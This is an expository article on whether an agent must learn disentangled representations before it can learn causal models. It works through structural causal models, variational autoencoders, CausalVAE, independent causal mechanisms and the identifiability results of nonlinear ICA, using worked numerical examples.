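# Disentanglement and causal models: must an agent separate the factors behind its observations to learn what causes what?

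## What are a causal model and a disentangled representation?

In machine learning, disentanglement is the separation of the distinct factors behind an agent's observations. Torresan and Baltieri's *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) gives the example of a red rubber ball bouncing on the ground. The ball's colour, shape and material reach the eye together in a single image, and no region of that image shows the material alone. Yet these factors have different causal roles. Rubber makes the ball bounce, and a punctured ball sags and stays where it lands, but the colour does not affect the bouncing. According to what Torresan and Baltieri call the disentanglement hypothesis, separating such factors is a crucial step towards understanding causes.

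The hypothesis concerns agents that start from raw data, as animals and robots do, where causes are hard to find. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that changing a single pixel is rarely meaningful, and that the background of a picture occupies different pixels in different images. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall, which changes two positions but a great many pixels. Causal representation learning is the study of how to learn causal variables, and the relations among them, from such observations. An influential view in the field is that an agent must recover the hidden factors as separate parts of its internal representation before it can learn a causal model.

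### Prediction and intervention

The frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but as Schölkopf and colleagues remark, changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. Counting storks can therefore help someone predict birth rates, but a government that wants to raise them needs to know what affects them.

Such correlations can come from a shared cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. The falling mercury predicts the storm very well, but pushing the mercury down by hand would not bring a storm, because neither affects the other.

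The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this observation into the principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, then either one influences the other or a third variable influences both. So storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Schölkopf and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, data on storks and births alone fit all three explanations equally well. More counting does not help, because the explanations differ in what they predict would happen if somebody changed the number of storks. To make such predictions, a model has to contain more than a probability distribution.

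### Structural causal models

A structural causal model supplies the missing part. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a rule for what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill and three equations, leaving out the noise:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
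- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The gas is connected (1) or not (0), the igniter is on (1) or off (0), and the meat is on the grill (1) or not (0). The knob runs from 0 for off to 3 for high. With everything on and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 by other means, perhaps by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. We represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and keeping the other two equations. The meat then comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3.

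That last detail distinguishes the model from ordinary algebra. Someone who sees a flame of 1 while the igniter is pressed can infer that the gas level is 1, but not if they set the flame to 1 themselves, because the flame then no longer depends on the gas. An intervention can affect only the variables that depend, directly or indirectly, on the one that was set.

For an agent that does not see the variables themselves, the model needs one more equation. Torresan and Baltieri write it, in essentials, like this:

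- S_j = h_j(parents of S_j, N_j), for each factor S_1, …, S_n
- X = g(S_1, …, S_n)

The factors S_j are the hidden variables, such as the material of the ball. The parents of a factor are its direct causes, and the noise term N_j stands for whatever else affects it. The noise terms are assumed to be independent of one another. A factor's mechanism h_j is the rule by which it depends on its direct causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to each factor it directly causes, and it cannot contain loops. The mixing function g turns the values of the factors into the agent's observation X. Torresan and Baltieri's full version also allows for noise at this step, such as the noise from a grainy camera.

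An intervention changes the mechanism of a chosen variable and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix the variable at a constant as the kerosene does, from soft ones, which alter the function or the noise so that the variable still responds to its causes. A partly blocked burner would be a soft intervention on the flame. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers dispute which real changes qualify as interventions, but they agree on the formal definition.

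A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together although neither causes the other. Suppose that two workshops make equal numbers of balls. The first paints 90 per cent of its balls red and makes 90 per cent of them from rubber, while both figures are 10 per cent for the second. Within each workshop, a ball's colour does not depend on its material. Rubber balls bounce and the others do not. Across both workshops, 82 per cent of red balls bounce, so colour helps to predict whether a ball will bounce.

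Now suppose somebody paints every ball red. This replaces the mechanism for colour with a constant and changes nothing else, so half of the balls still bounce. In the usual notation, P(bounces | red) is 0.82 while P(bounces | do(red)) is 0.5, where "do" marks a value that someone has set. The two probabilities differ because of a confounder, the workshop, which influences both colour and material. An agent that had only watched would have the first number and might easily mistake it for the second.

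### Disentangled representations

The structural causal model describes the world, while a representation is the agent's internal description of an observation. The coordinates of that description are called codes. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find no widely agreed definition of disentangled codes. An early and much-cited definition requires that a change in one code correspond to a change in one factor; others require that a change in one factor alter only one code.

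Torresan and Baltieri take their definition of disentanglement from Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), whose *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* compares existing definitions within a single mathematical framework. The simplest form of the definition uses only sets and functions. Let S be the set of all combinations of factor values, X the set of possible observations, and Z the set of all combinations of code values. The mixing function g maps S to X, and an encoding function f maps X to Z. Applying g and then f gives a function m from factors to codes, m(s) = f(g(s)), and the definition places its conditions on m.

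Disentanglement requires that identical observations come from identical factors. Otherwise, no encoder could tell the factors apart. This is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, when each observation is a single photograph and two boxes look the same but differ in weight.

Granted that, the conditions are these:

- **Modularity.** Each code depends on one factor only, so that m(s_1, …, s_n) = (m_1(s_1), …, m_n(s_n)).
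- **Informativeness.** The codes together determine the factors. In symbols, there is a function i with i(m(s)) = s for every combination s.
- **The strict version.** Each factor is recoverable from its own code alone, s_j = i_j(z_j), without a look at the others.

Zhang and Sugiyama use small counterexamples to show why no single condition is enough. An encoder that gives every observation the same codes is perfectly modular, since no code depends on more than one factor, but its codes carry no information about the factors. If the factors are the coordinates of a point, an encoder that rotates the axes loses no information but mixes the factors. An encoder could also put a complete copy of all the factors into every code. Each factor could then be read from its own code, as the strict version requires, even though every code would depend on every factor.

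Modularity and informativeness together imply the strict version. If only one factor varies, say the material of the ball, then by modularity only the code for material can change. If two materials gave the same value of that code, the two complete sets of codes would be identical, and no function could recover the material from them, which contradicts informativeness. So the code for material must take a different value for each material, and that code alone is enough to identify the material. Torresan and Baltieri list the strict version as a separate requirement, but by Zhang and Sugiyama's theorem, any modular and informative encoder meets it.

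None of the conditions involves causes. A representation could have separate codes for colour, shape and material but no information about which of them makes the ball bounce. An agent would still have to learn the mechanisms h_j, and the dispute is about whether it needs the codes first.

### A sum and a difference

Entanglement is easiest to see when no information is missing. For example, the two factors might be wall switches, each off (0) or on (1), and an encoder might output their sum and difference.

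| s1 | s2 | z1 = s1 + s2 | z2 = s1 − s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The four states of the switches give four different pairs of codes, so the encoder is informative, and one can recover the switches exactly using s1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and s2 = (z1 − z2)/2. But the encoder is not modular, because turning on the first switch raises both codes by one. The first switch also can't be read from either code alone. When z1 is 1, one switch is on, but it could be either one. When z2 is 0, the switches are either both off or both on.

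Suppose an agent took z1 and z2 for the real variables. Whenever one switch flipped, the agent would see both variables change. To change z1 while holding z2 at 0, it would have to flip both switches at once, and even then it could not move z1 from 0 to 1. A simple mechanism, such as "the first switch turns on the lamp", would become a rule about the combination of z1 and z2. The rule would still be correct, so entangled codes make causal facts harder to state but do not destroy them.

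The *Causal Models* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a related warning. If X, Y and Z are independent and causally unrelated, the sums X + Y and Y + Z are still statistically dependent because both contain Y. Someone who applied Reichenbach's principle to the two sums would look for a cause, even though the dependence comes only from a poor choice of variables.

A representation stays disentangled if the encoder swaps the switches, so that z1 = s2 and z2 = s1, or relabels a switch's values, so that z1 = 1 − s1 and the code is 1 when the switch is off. Each code still depends on one switch and determines it. Researchers who study identifiability, the property that the available data and assumptions fix the factors uniquely, therefore require only that the factors be recovered up to such changes of order and labelling.

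### Why separate factors need not be independent

Disentangled factors need not be statistically independent, though a good deal of research has treated the two properties as the same. Body height and foot length are distinct features of a person, and one can imagine either changing without the other, but tall people tend to have long feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to illustrate the problem that a system trained on such data might well store both features in a single code for size. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a fork and a knife, which usually appear together on a table but which a good representation would still treat as two things.

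If one factor causes another, the two will normally be correlated, and so will two factors that share a common cause. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that the factors are all independent only in the special case where the causal graph has no arrows. A method that requires independent codes therefore assumes away the relations that a causal model is supposed to describe.

The definition in terms of sets and functions still applies here, because it does not refer to how often combinations occur. In the example of the two workshops, red rubber balls are common and red wooden ones rare, but a code for colour and a code for material can still be modular and informative. A problem arises when some combinations never occur. Torresan and Baltieri consider an agent that has only ever seen bouncing balls that were red and made of rubber. Such an agent could take colour and material for one joint factor,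 and none of its observations would contradict this.

Definitions that do refer to probabilities must allow for correlations between factors. A banana's shape carries information about its colour, since most bananas are yellow, some are green and hardly any are red. Even a good code for shape will therefore carry some information about colour, so it would fail a rule that each code may be informative about only one factor. Almudévar and Ortega instead propose that the code for shape must add no information about colour once the shape is known. Among bananas, for example, the code must not differ between green and yellow ones. They extend the rule to nuisances such as shadows and the background, and show that it amounts to requiring the code to contain everything the observation reveals about its factor and nothing else.

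Codes can also be independent without being disentangled. If each switch is on half of the time, independently of the other, their sum and difference have zero correlation, but these codes are as entangled as before. If we replace the switches with independent bell-shaped (Gaussian) quantities of equal spread, the sum and difference are fully independent. Moran and Aragam describe the general case, in which any rotation of independent Gaussian factors of equal spread leaves their distribution unchanged.

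### Encoders and variational autoencoders

In practice, f is a neural network called the encoder, which takes an observation and returns codes. A second network, the decoder, takes codes and returns an observation. An autoencoder is these two networks trained together so that the output resembles the input. This training requires no labels. An ordinary autoencoder assigns each observation a single point in the space of codes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that these points can collect in isolated clusters, and that decoding a point from the empty regions between them yields nonsense.

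Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps an observation x to a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z. Training maximises E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x from codes drawn from q. The second is a penalty that grows as q departs from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution for which researchers usually choose independent Gaussians. Kingma and Welling note in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) that the variational autoencoder is widely used to search for disentangled and causal factors, and most of the methods that later experiments compare are variants of it.

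The best-known variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, to push the codes harder towards independence. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, report that disentanglement scores typically peak at intermediate values of β and collapse at higher ones. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that a large β drives the information in the codes to zero. The encoder is then close to Zhang and Sugiyama's first counterexample, which is modular but useless.

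The independent prior causes another problem when the factors are correlated. Suppose a variational autoencoder had one code for height and one for foot length. Because its prior treats the two as independent, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, and so fit the data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model with such a prior can match the distribution of correlated data perfectly only if its codes are entangled. Better training, if anything, makes this worse, because the training objective itself favours entangled codes.

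Schölkopf and colleagues sketch an architecture that avoids the conflict by placing a structural causal model between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder outputs the noise terms N_j, which are assumed to be independent and so suit an independent prior. The mechanisms then compute the factors from the noise, and the decoder turns the factors into an image. This works if the designer knows the graph. Otherwise, the network can learn the mechanisms and the mixing function as one block, which leaves the causal graph as an unspecified part of the decoder.

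## Why would an agent need separate factors to learn causes?

Many studies of causal reasoning in people and animals use a model whose variables the researcher has already chosen. Torresan and Baltieri object that this skips the main question, which is how the agent came to have a causal model. An agent starts from its own observations, without being given a list of variables. They look to disentanglement for an answer. One account, which they describe as among the most influential, treats disentanglement as a component of causal models and says it makes concrete a process "deemed necessary for an agent to learn a causal characterisation" of its world.

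### Where the claim comes from

The idea was proposed before it was described in causal terms. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that an artificial intelligence must understand the world, and can do so only by learning to disentangle the explanatory factors, or factors of variation, hidden in its sensory data. An image, for example, depends on the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. A shadow across an object can look like an edge where there is none, so to identify the object's shape, a system has to separate the object from the shadow.

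Bengio and colleagues argued for separating factors because it helps with prediction and reuse. What a system learns about one factor usually holds for many settings of the others, so what it learns about shapes in daylight should still apply under a lamp. Different tasks also call for different factors. A system trained to ignore lighting discards information that a later task might need, so they recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. These arguments don't depend on interventions. Bengio and colleagues also left open what training objective would produce such a representation.

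Schölkopf and colleagues, one of the two sources that Torresan and Baltieri cite for the claim, connected disentanglement to causality. They observe that most research on causal inference takes the causal variables as given, which an agent with only raw data cannot do. They say that recovering the full causal structure may often be unreasonable, but that a network might extract some high-level variables that support the causal statements its tasks require. If the world is modular, they write, it would be "prudent" for a model to have corresponding modules.

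The other source, *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021), calls a representation disentangled if its coordinates stand for features that do not causally affect each other, though a common cause may correlate them. In pictures of animals, for example, fur colour does not affect the number of legs, but the animal's genes affect both. Wang and Jordan use this definition to derive a way to measure disentanglement in ordinary data. They study how causal inference can help produce useful representations, and contrast this with research on how representation learning can help causal inference. Torresan and Baltieri need the latter, so the paper offers little support for the claim that an agent must disentangle factors to learn causes.

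The two sources also use "disentangled" differently. Altitude affects temperature, so by Wang and Jordan's definition a representation with one code for each would not be disentangled. Schölkopf and colleagues, however, use the same pair to illustrate what they call a disentangled description. The citations do not settle the matter, so the claim depends on the argument for it.

### The argument in steps

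The argument can take this form:

1. Causal knowledge is knowledge of what happens under interventions on variables.
2. Raw observations, such as pixels, are not suitable variables.
3. To learn which variable makes a difference to an outcome, an agent must observe that variable changing while the others stay fixed.
4. To do this, the agent must represent the variables apart.

It would follow that an agent that starts from raw observations needs separate codes for the factors before it can learn a causal model.

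Few researchers in this field would dispute the link between causes and interventions, which the stork example illustrates, but an agent can know more or less about an intervention. Torresan and Baltieri describe an agent that has learned that food tends to appear when it presses a button. Another agent also knows that the button works a dispenser, and that food comes out only if nothing blocks the mechanism. Both can predict what pressing the button will usually do, but only the second would think of clearing a blockage. Torresan and Baltieri call the second agent's model more explicit, and they connect this explicit kind of knowledge with disentanglement.

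There is also a strong case against using pixels as the variables. In a photograph of a face, the person's identity and expression affect the same pixels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) notes that identity could dominate the pixels even when the task is to recognise the expression. But this shows only that the agent needs better variables than pixels. For a photograph of two wall switches, the sum and difference of their positions would be much better variables than the pixels, even though they are entangled, since each depends on both switches.

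The need for separate variation is mainly a requirement on the data. Strictly, the factors need not vary one at a time, because an experimenter can vary several at once, in different combinations, and work out their separate effects afterwards. The combinations must differ, because an agent that has seen only red rubber balls bounce cannot tell whether colour or material matters, however it represents them.

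The argument depends most on its last step, which turns a requirement on the data into a requirement on the agent. This step fails for codes that mix the factors without losing information, but it is more plausible when mixing loses information. For example, an agent with a single code for "red and rubber" cannot work out which of the two makes the ball bounce, and it would have no reason to look for a blue rubber ball.

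In the example of the two wall switches, the codes are z1 = s1 + s2 and z2 = s1 − s2. If the first switch turns on a lamp, an agent that has seen all four states can learn that the lamp is on when the codes add up to 2 and off when they add up to 0. It can also learn that a certain arm movement raises both codes by one. It can then predict that this movement will turn on the lamp when it is off. This is a correct prediction about an intervention, even though neither code stands for a switch.

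Because z1 + z2 is twice the position of the first switch, the agent could be said to separate the factors when it applies the rule. That separation happens in the calculation that uses the codes. Requiring it is weaker than requiring the representation itself to be disentangled, and nearly any agent that acts correctly on causes would meet this weaker requirement.

The step seems more plausible as a claim about the difficulty of learning. Ten two-valued factors have 1,024 possible combinations. If an agent gave each combination its own unrelated label, it would have to check whether the lamp was on for every one of them. With a code for each switch, it would only have to discover which of the ten codes matters. Bengio and colleagues make a similar counting argument for representations in which many features combine. But that argument doesn't favor disentangled codes in particular, because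 sums and differences of the factors combine in this way too. How much harder entanglement makes learning depends on how the codes mix the factors and on what the agent can compute from them.

### Causal factorisation and independent mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues have another reason to want the causal parts of a model kept separate, which concerns what happens when conditions change. It begins with a way of writing the joint probability of all the factors:

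P(S_1, …, S_n) = P(S_1 | parents of S_1) × … × P(S_n | parents of S_n)

or, for short, P(S) = ∏ P(S_i | parents of S_i). Each term gives the probability of one factor's values once its direct causes are known. It is the factor's mechanism, written as a probability. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the causal, or disentangled, factorisation.

There are many other ways to split up the same distribution. With two factors, P(S_1)P(S_2 | S_1) and P(S_2)P(S_1 | S_2) always give the same joint probabilities, whichever factor is the cause, so they describe a fixed set of data equally well. They are no longer equally good once the data come from more than one place. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high and low stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model trained in one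 country to predict temperature from altitude should therefore work in the other, but a model trained to predict altitude from temperature should not.

We can count the changes in a smaller example. Let S_1 be 1 if it rained overnight, and S_2 be 1 if a garden path is wet in the morning. The path is wet after 80 per cent of rainy nights, since wind sometimes dries it, and after 20 per cent of dry nights, because of a sprinkler. It rains on half of all nights. Now the gardener moves to a region where it rains on 90 per cent of nights, and installs the same kind of path and sprinkler.

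| Factorisation | Quantity | Old region | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(S_1 = 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Causal | P(S_2 = 1 given S_1 = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Causal | P(S_2 = 1 given S_1 = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse | P(S_2 = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Reverse | P(S_1 = 1 given S_2 = 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Reverse | P(S_1 = 1 given S_2 = 0) | 0.20 | 0.69 |

In the new region, the path is wet on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of mornings. Rain and a wet path occur together on 0.72 of them, so the probability of rain given a wet path is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Only one number in one term of the causal factorisation has changed, but both terms of the reverse factorisation have. A gardener who still used the old reverse figures would see a dry path and put the chance of overnight rain at 20 per cent, when it is 69 per cent.

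The same thing happens if the mechanism for the path changes instead. Suppose the gardener stays in the old region but lays gravel, which drains better, so the path is wet after only 60 per cent of rainy nights. Again, one number changes in the causal factorisation, while all three change in the reverse one: the probability of a wet path falls to 0.40, and the probability of rain becomes 0.75 given a wet path and 0.33 given a dry one.

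This pattern follows from what Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms of a system are autonomous modules that do not influence or inform one another. This means that someone can change one mechanism, for instance by laying gravel, without changing the rest, and that knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about another. To make the second condition precise, one can encode each mechanism as a string of bits and call two mechanisms independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

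The part about information leads to a testable prediction. Suppose a system is learning to predict an effect from its cause, and it receives many extra examples of the cause without the effect. If the principle holds, these examples should not help, because the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism. Extra examples of the effect alone can help a system that predicts the cause from the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues report that an earlier study found this pattern in data, which is some evidence for the principle.

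Factors can be correlated even when the mechanisms that produce them are independent. Rain and a wet path are strongly correlated, but how often it rains and how well the path drains are independent of each other.

Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. It states that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few terms of the causal factorisation, but may change many or all terms of other factorisations. Bengio and colleagues had made the related observation that only a few factors tend to change from one moment to the next. The hypothesis is an empirical claim and has exceptions. For example, a change of season might affect the rain, the drying of the path and the use of the sprinkler all at once. Where the hypothesis holds, an agent in a new place can keep most of its model and relearn only a small part, so it should need fewer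 examples.

This is a good argument for modelling causes in the right direction, but it less clearly supports separate codes, because the comparison takes S_1 and S_2 as given and concerns only how to arrange them. Schölkopf and colleagues note the same limitation in several experiments on learning causal models with neural networks, where the learner received meaningful variables instead of having to extract them from pixels.

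Sparse changes alone may not reveal the right variables either. Suppose the gardener keeps the code for rain but replaces the one for wetness with a code for surprise, which is 1 if the path is wet after a dry night or dry after a rainy one. The new code depends on both factors, so the representation is entangled. Yet the probability of a surprise is 0.2 after both rainy and dry nights, in both regions. When the gardener moves, only the probability of rain changes, just as with the original factors. A learner that looked for sparse changes would have no reason to prefer wetness to surprise.

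Hosing the path every morning would expose the difference. The path's wetness would no longer depend on the rain. Surprise would depend on it completely, because a wet path is a surprise only after a dry night. Schölkopf and colleagues accept the general point that the factors a learner can separate depend on the interventions it observes.

### Weak and strong disentanglement

The gardener's two codes also omit the fact that rain wets the path. Torresan and Baltieri distinguish two degrees of disentanglement. Weak disentanglement recovers the factors and their link to observations, but not the causal relations among the factors. Strong disentanglement also recovers those relations and any confounders. In the garden, a weakly disentangled representation would have one code for rain and one for wetness, and a strongly disentangled one would add the arrow from rain to wetness.

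Torresan and Baltieri suggest that weak disentanglement suits the properties of an object, such as a ball's colour, shape and material, and that strong disentanglement suits separate objects, such as the wind, the ground and a player. They argue that properties cannot have causal relations with one another, or they would not be different properties. This is hard to accept, because the temperature and pressure of the air in a ball are different properties, and warming the ball raises the pressure. However, the distinction between weak and strong disentanglement does not depend on this suggestion, and it helps make the thesis more exact. The thesis is that an agent needs a weakly disentangled representation to learn causes, even though such a representation is not yet a causal model, because it has no mechanisms linking the factors.

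Their example of strong disentanglement is the system in *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Like the architecture that Schölkopf and colleagues sketch, it is a variational autoencoder with a structural causal model between the encoder and the decoder. Yang and colleagues credit Schölkopf with arguing that causal disentanglement is necessary, and say that, to their knowledge, their system is the first to implement it successfully. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) groups the system with research that rejects the usual assumption that factors are independent.

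Yang and colleagues illustrate the system with pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The position of the light and the angle of the pendulum determine the shadow's position and length. These four factors cannot all be independent, so an ordinary variational autoencoder may fail to find them.

Two layers lie between the encoder, which outputs the noise terms ε, and the decoder:

1. A causal layer turns the noise into codes z by solving z = Aᵀz + ε. The entry A_ji of the matrix A is the strength of the arrow from code j to code i, and a constraint during training keeps the graph free of loops.
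2. A mask layer computes each code again from its direct causes. It multiplies every code by the strength of its arrow to the code in question, so that codes with no arrow drop out.

The mask layer makes interventions possible. Fixing a code as it enters the layer changes the effects of that code but not its causes. In the linear version, if the arrow from the light to the shadow's length had a strength of 0.5, raising the code for the light by 2 would raise the code for the length by 1. Changing the code for the length would not affect the code for the light. Yang and colleagues used such interventions to produce pictures that were not in the training data, such as a pendulum and a light with no shadow. They also tested the system on photographs of faces, and report that it identified the causal graph with good accuracy.

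CausalVAE matters for the thesis because it learns the codes and the graph at the same time. An agent therefore need not finish separating the factors before it starts to learn what causes what. Learning the graph may even help separate the factors, since it can affect which codes the network learns.

The other is that the system needs labels. Every training image comes with a value for each concept, and training draws each code towards the label of its own concept. Yang and colleagues also use the labels to learn the graph. People have therefore decided in advance what the factors are and which code represents each one. CausalVAE shows that a network can hold a causal model over separate codes and use it to predict the effects of interventions, but not that an agent could find the factors unaided or would have failed without them. Labels are still common in such methods, and *FlexCausal*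 (2026), which allows more flexible mechanisms, also trains on labelled images.

CausalVAE also cannot represent a confounder outside its labelled concepts, because its noise terms are independent. It is therefore strongly disentangled, in Torresan and Baltieri's full sense, only if somebody has labelled every common cause. They also note that CausalVAE handles only still images. An agent's actions have later effects, so its model would need arrows from the factors at one moment to the factors at the next.

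### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that disentanglement is necessary could mean at least three things: that a causal model by definition includes separate factors, that an agent has to separate the factors as a step in learning causes, or that separate factors help an agent learn from little data. Evidence against one of these isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

If separate factors are part of what a causal model is, the thesis is nearly true by definition. A structural causal model consists of distinct variables and their mechanisms, so an agent whose internal model has exactly that form must keep the variables separate. Torresan and Baltieri seem to mean something like this when they call disentanglement a component of causal models. No experiment could refute the thesis in this sense, but we learn little about agents from it, because an agent might correctly predict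 the effects of its actions without having a model of that form. The agent with the sum and difference codes has no such model. We could still call its internal state a causal model if we counted any state that yields the right predictions, but then causal models would not need separate codes.

The strongest reading is that an agent must form separate factors in order to learn causes. This reading best fits Torresan and Baltieri's phrase about a process necessary to learn, and it is the one the four-step argument is meant to establish. A single agent that learned what its interventions do without ever forming separate codes would refute it. The agent with the switches is such a counterexample in theory, though someone chose its codes by hand and its world has four states. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks can do the same in richer worlds. Animals are harder to use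 as evidence, because solving a causal task does not reveal how an animal's brain encodes the factors.

Disentanglement is much easier to defend as a practical aid than as a requirement, because an agent that can learn causes without separate codes could still learn them faster with them. Schölkopf and colleagues mostly defend it as an aid, arguing that an agent with modular knowledge should need fewer examples to adapt. Bengio and colleagues remark that understanding is possible only through disentangling, but the reasons they give are about reuse, so they too mostly defend it as an aid.

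One can test this by giving the same learner disentangled codes in one run and entangled codes in another, and counting the examples it needs each time. The result will depend on the learner. A learner that can add codes together will learn the rule for the lamp about as easily from the sum and difference of the switches as from the switches themselves. A learner that can use only one code at a time will learn the rule at once from the switches, but never from their sum and difference.

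## Can an agent recover the factors by watching alone?

Watching alone is not enough for an agent to learn a separate code for each factor, though many researchers hoped that neural networks could do this with unlabelled images. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of codes explain the same observations equally well, including codes that mix all the factors. An agent that has only watched bouncing balls, however many, could therefore end up with codes that mix colour and material.

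### Identifiability

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a statistical model (a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters) identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of the data. In symbols, if P_θ(x) = P_θ′(x) for every observation x, then θ = θ′.

Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter, the probability of heads. The model is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal that probability. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and showing heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation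 of 4. No number of tosses can show which pair the computer is using. Because the problem is in the model, a better learning method would not help.

An agent that only watches the world knows neither the mixing function nor the distribution of the factors. It doesn't need to recover the order of the factors or the scale of each one, but it does need data that rule out codes that mix them.

### Two factors and a rotation

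The simplest failure needs only two factors. Suppose that pictures of a ball vary in the ball's size, s1, and its brightness, s2. The two are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(s1, s2) = (1/2π) exp(−(s1² + s2²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new codes:

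- z1 = (s1 − s2)/√2
- z2 = (s1 + s2)/√2

Squaring and adding these shows that z1² + z2² = s1² + s2². Since a rotation does not stretch or squeeze the space, the joint density of z1 and z2 has the same formula as that of s1 and s2, so the rotated codes are also independent and standard normal.

Yet each code mixes both factors. A high z2 means a large, bright ball, and a high z1 means a large, dim one. When size and brightness are both 1, z1 is 0 and z2 is 1.41. If brightness alone rises to 2, both codes change, z1 to −0.71 and z2 to 2.12.

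Two agents, Anna and Ben, see the same pictures. Anna's codes are size and brightness, and her mixing function is g. Ben uses the rotated codes, and his mixing function is g′(z1, z2) = g((z1 + z2)/√2, (z2 − z1)/√2), which undoes the rotation before it produces the picture. Anna and Ben assign the same probability to every possible picture, so no amount of passive data could favour one over the other. The same is true for a rotation by 30 degrees or any other angle.

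Ben has lost no information, because he can calculate any ball's size and brightness from his codes. He differs from Anna only in what he counts as a change to a single thing.

### Why other distributions do not help

The example relies on a special property of the bell curve, and for some kinds of mixing that property is the only problem. Suppose the mixing is linear, so that each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the factors, and each factor is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The factors fill a square when plotted against each other, and a 45-degree rotation stands that square on one corner. When the rotated code z2 is at its maximum of 1.41, the other code, z1, can only be 0. The rotated codes are therefore dependent, and an agent that knew the factors were independent could reject them.

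Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to separate linear mixtures. Sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves, so ICA looks for the combinations of measurements that are least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues show it recovering four original signals from four mixed measurements. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that this works when the factors are independent and not Gaussian.

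Pictures, however, are not weighted sums of factors such as position and size. When the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is no longer enough to recover the factors, whatever their distribution. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct families of them. Later researchers usually cite their fuller 1999 account.

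The basic construction goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952. Imagine pictures with only two pixels. Take the brightness of the first pixel as one code. For the other code, take the second pixel's percentile rank among all pictures in which the first pixel is equally bright:

g(x1, x2) = P(second pixel is darker than x2 | first pixel = x1)

These ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the brightness of the first pixel, so the two codes are independent. Together they also determine both pixels. If independence were the test, a single pixel would count as a factor, which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. The construction can also start from any smooth combination of the two pixels, so there are infinitely many solutions.

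### The theorem for disentanglement

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of the result that applies directly to disentanglement. They showed that for two or more independent factors that vary continuously, infinitely many invertible functions turn the factors into codes with exactly the same joint distribution, where almost everywhere each code responds to a change in any factor.

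The proof reduces every case to the rotation of bell curves:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile rank, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank with the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the results, at an angle that mixes all of them.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each code has the distribution of an original factor.

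For example, suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The second step turns these into 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and the last step turns both into 0.82. If the first factor now falls to 0.5, both codes fall to 0.5. The last step also bends the data back into an upright square, removing the tilt that reveals the rotation in the linear case.

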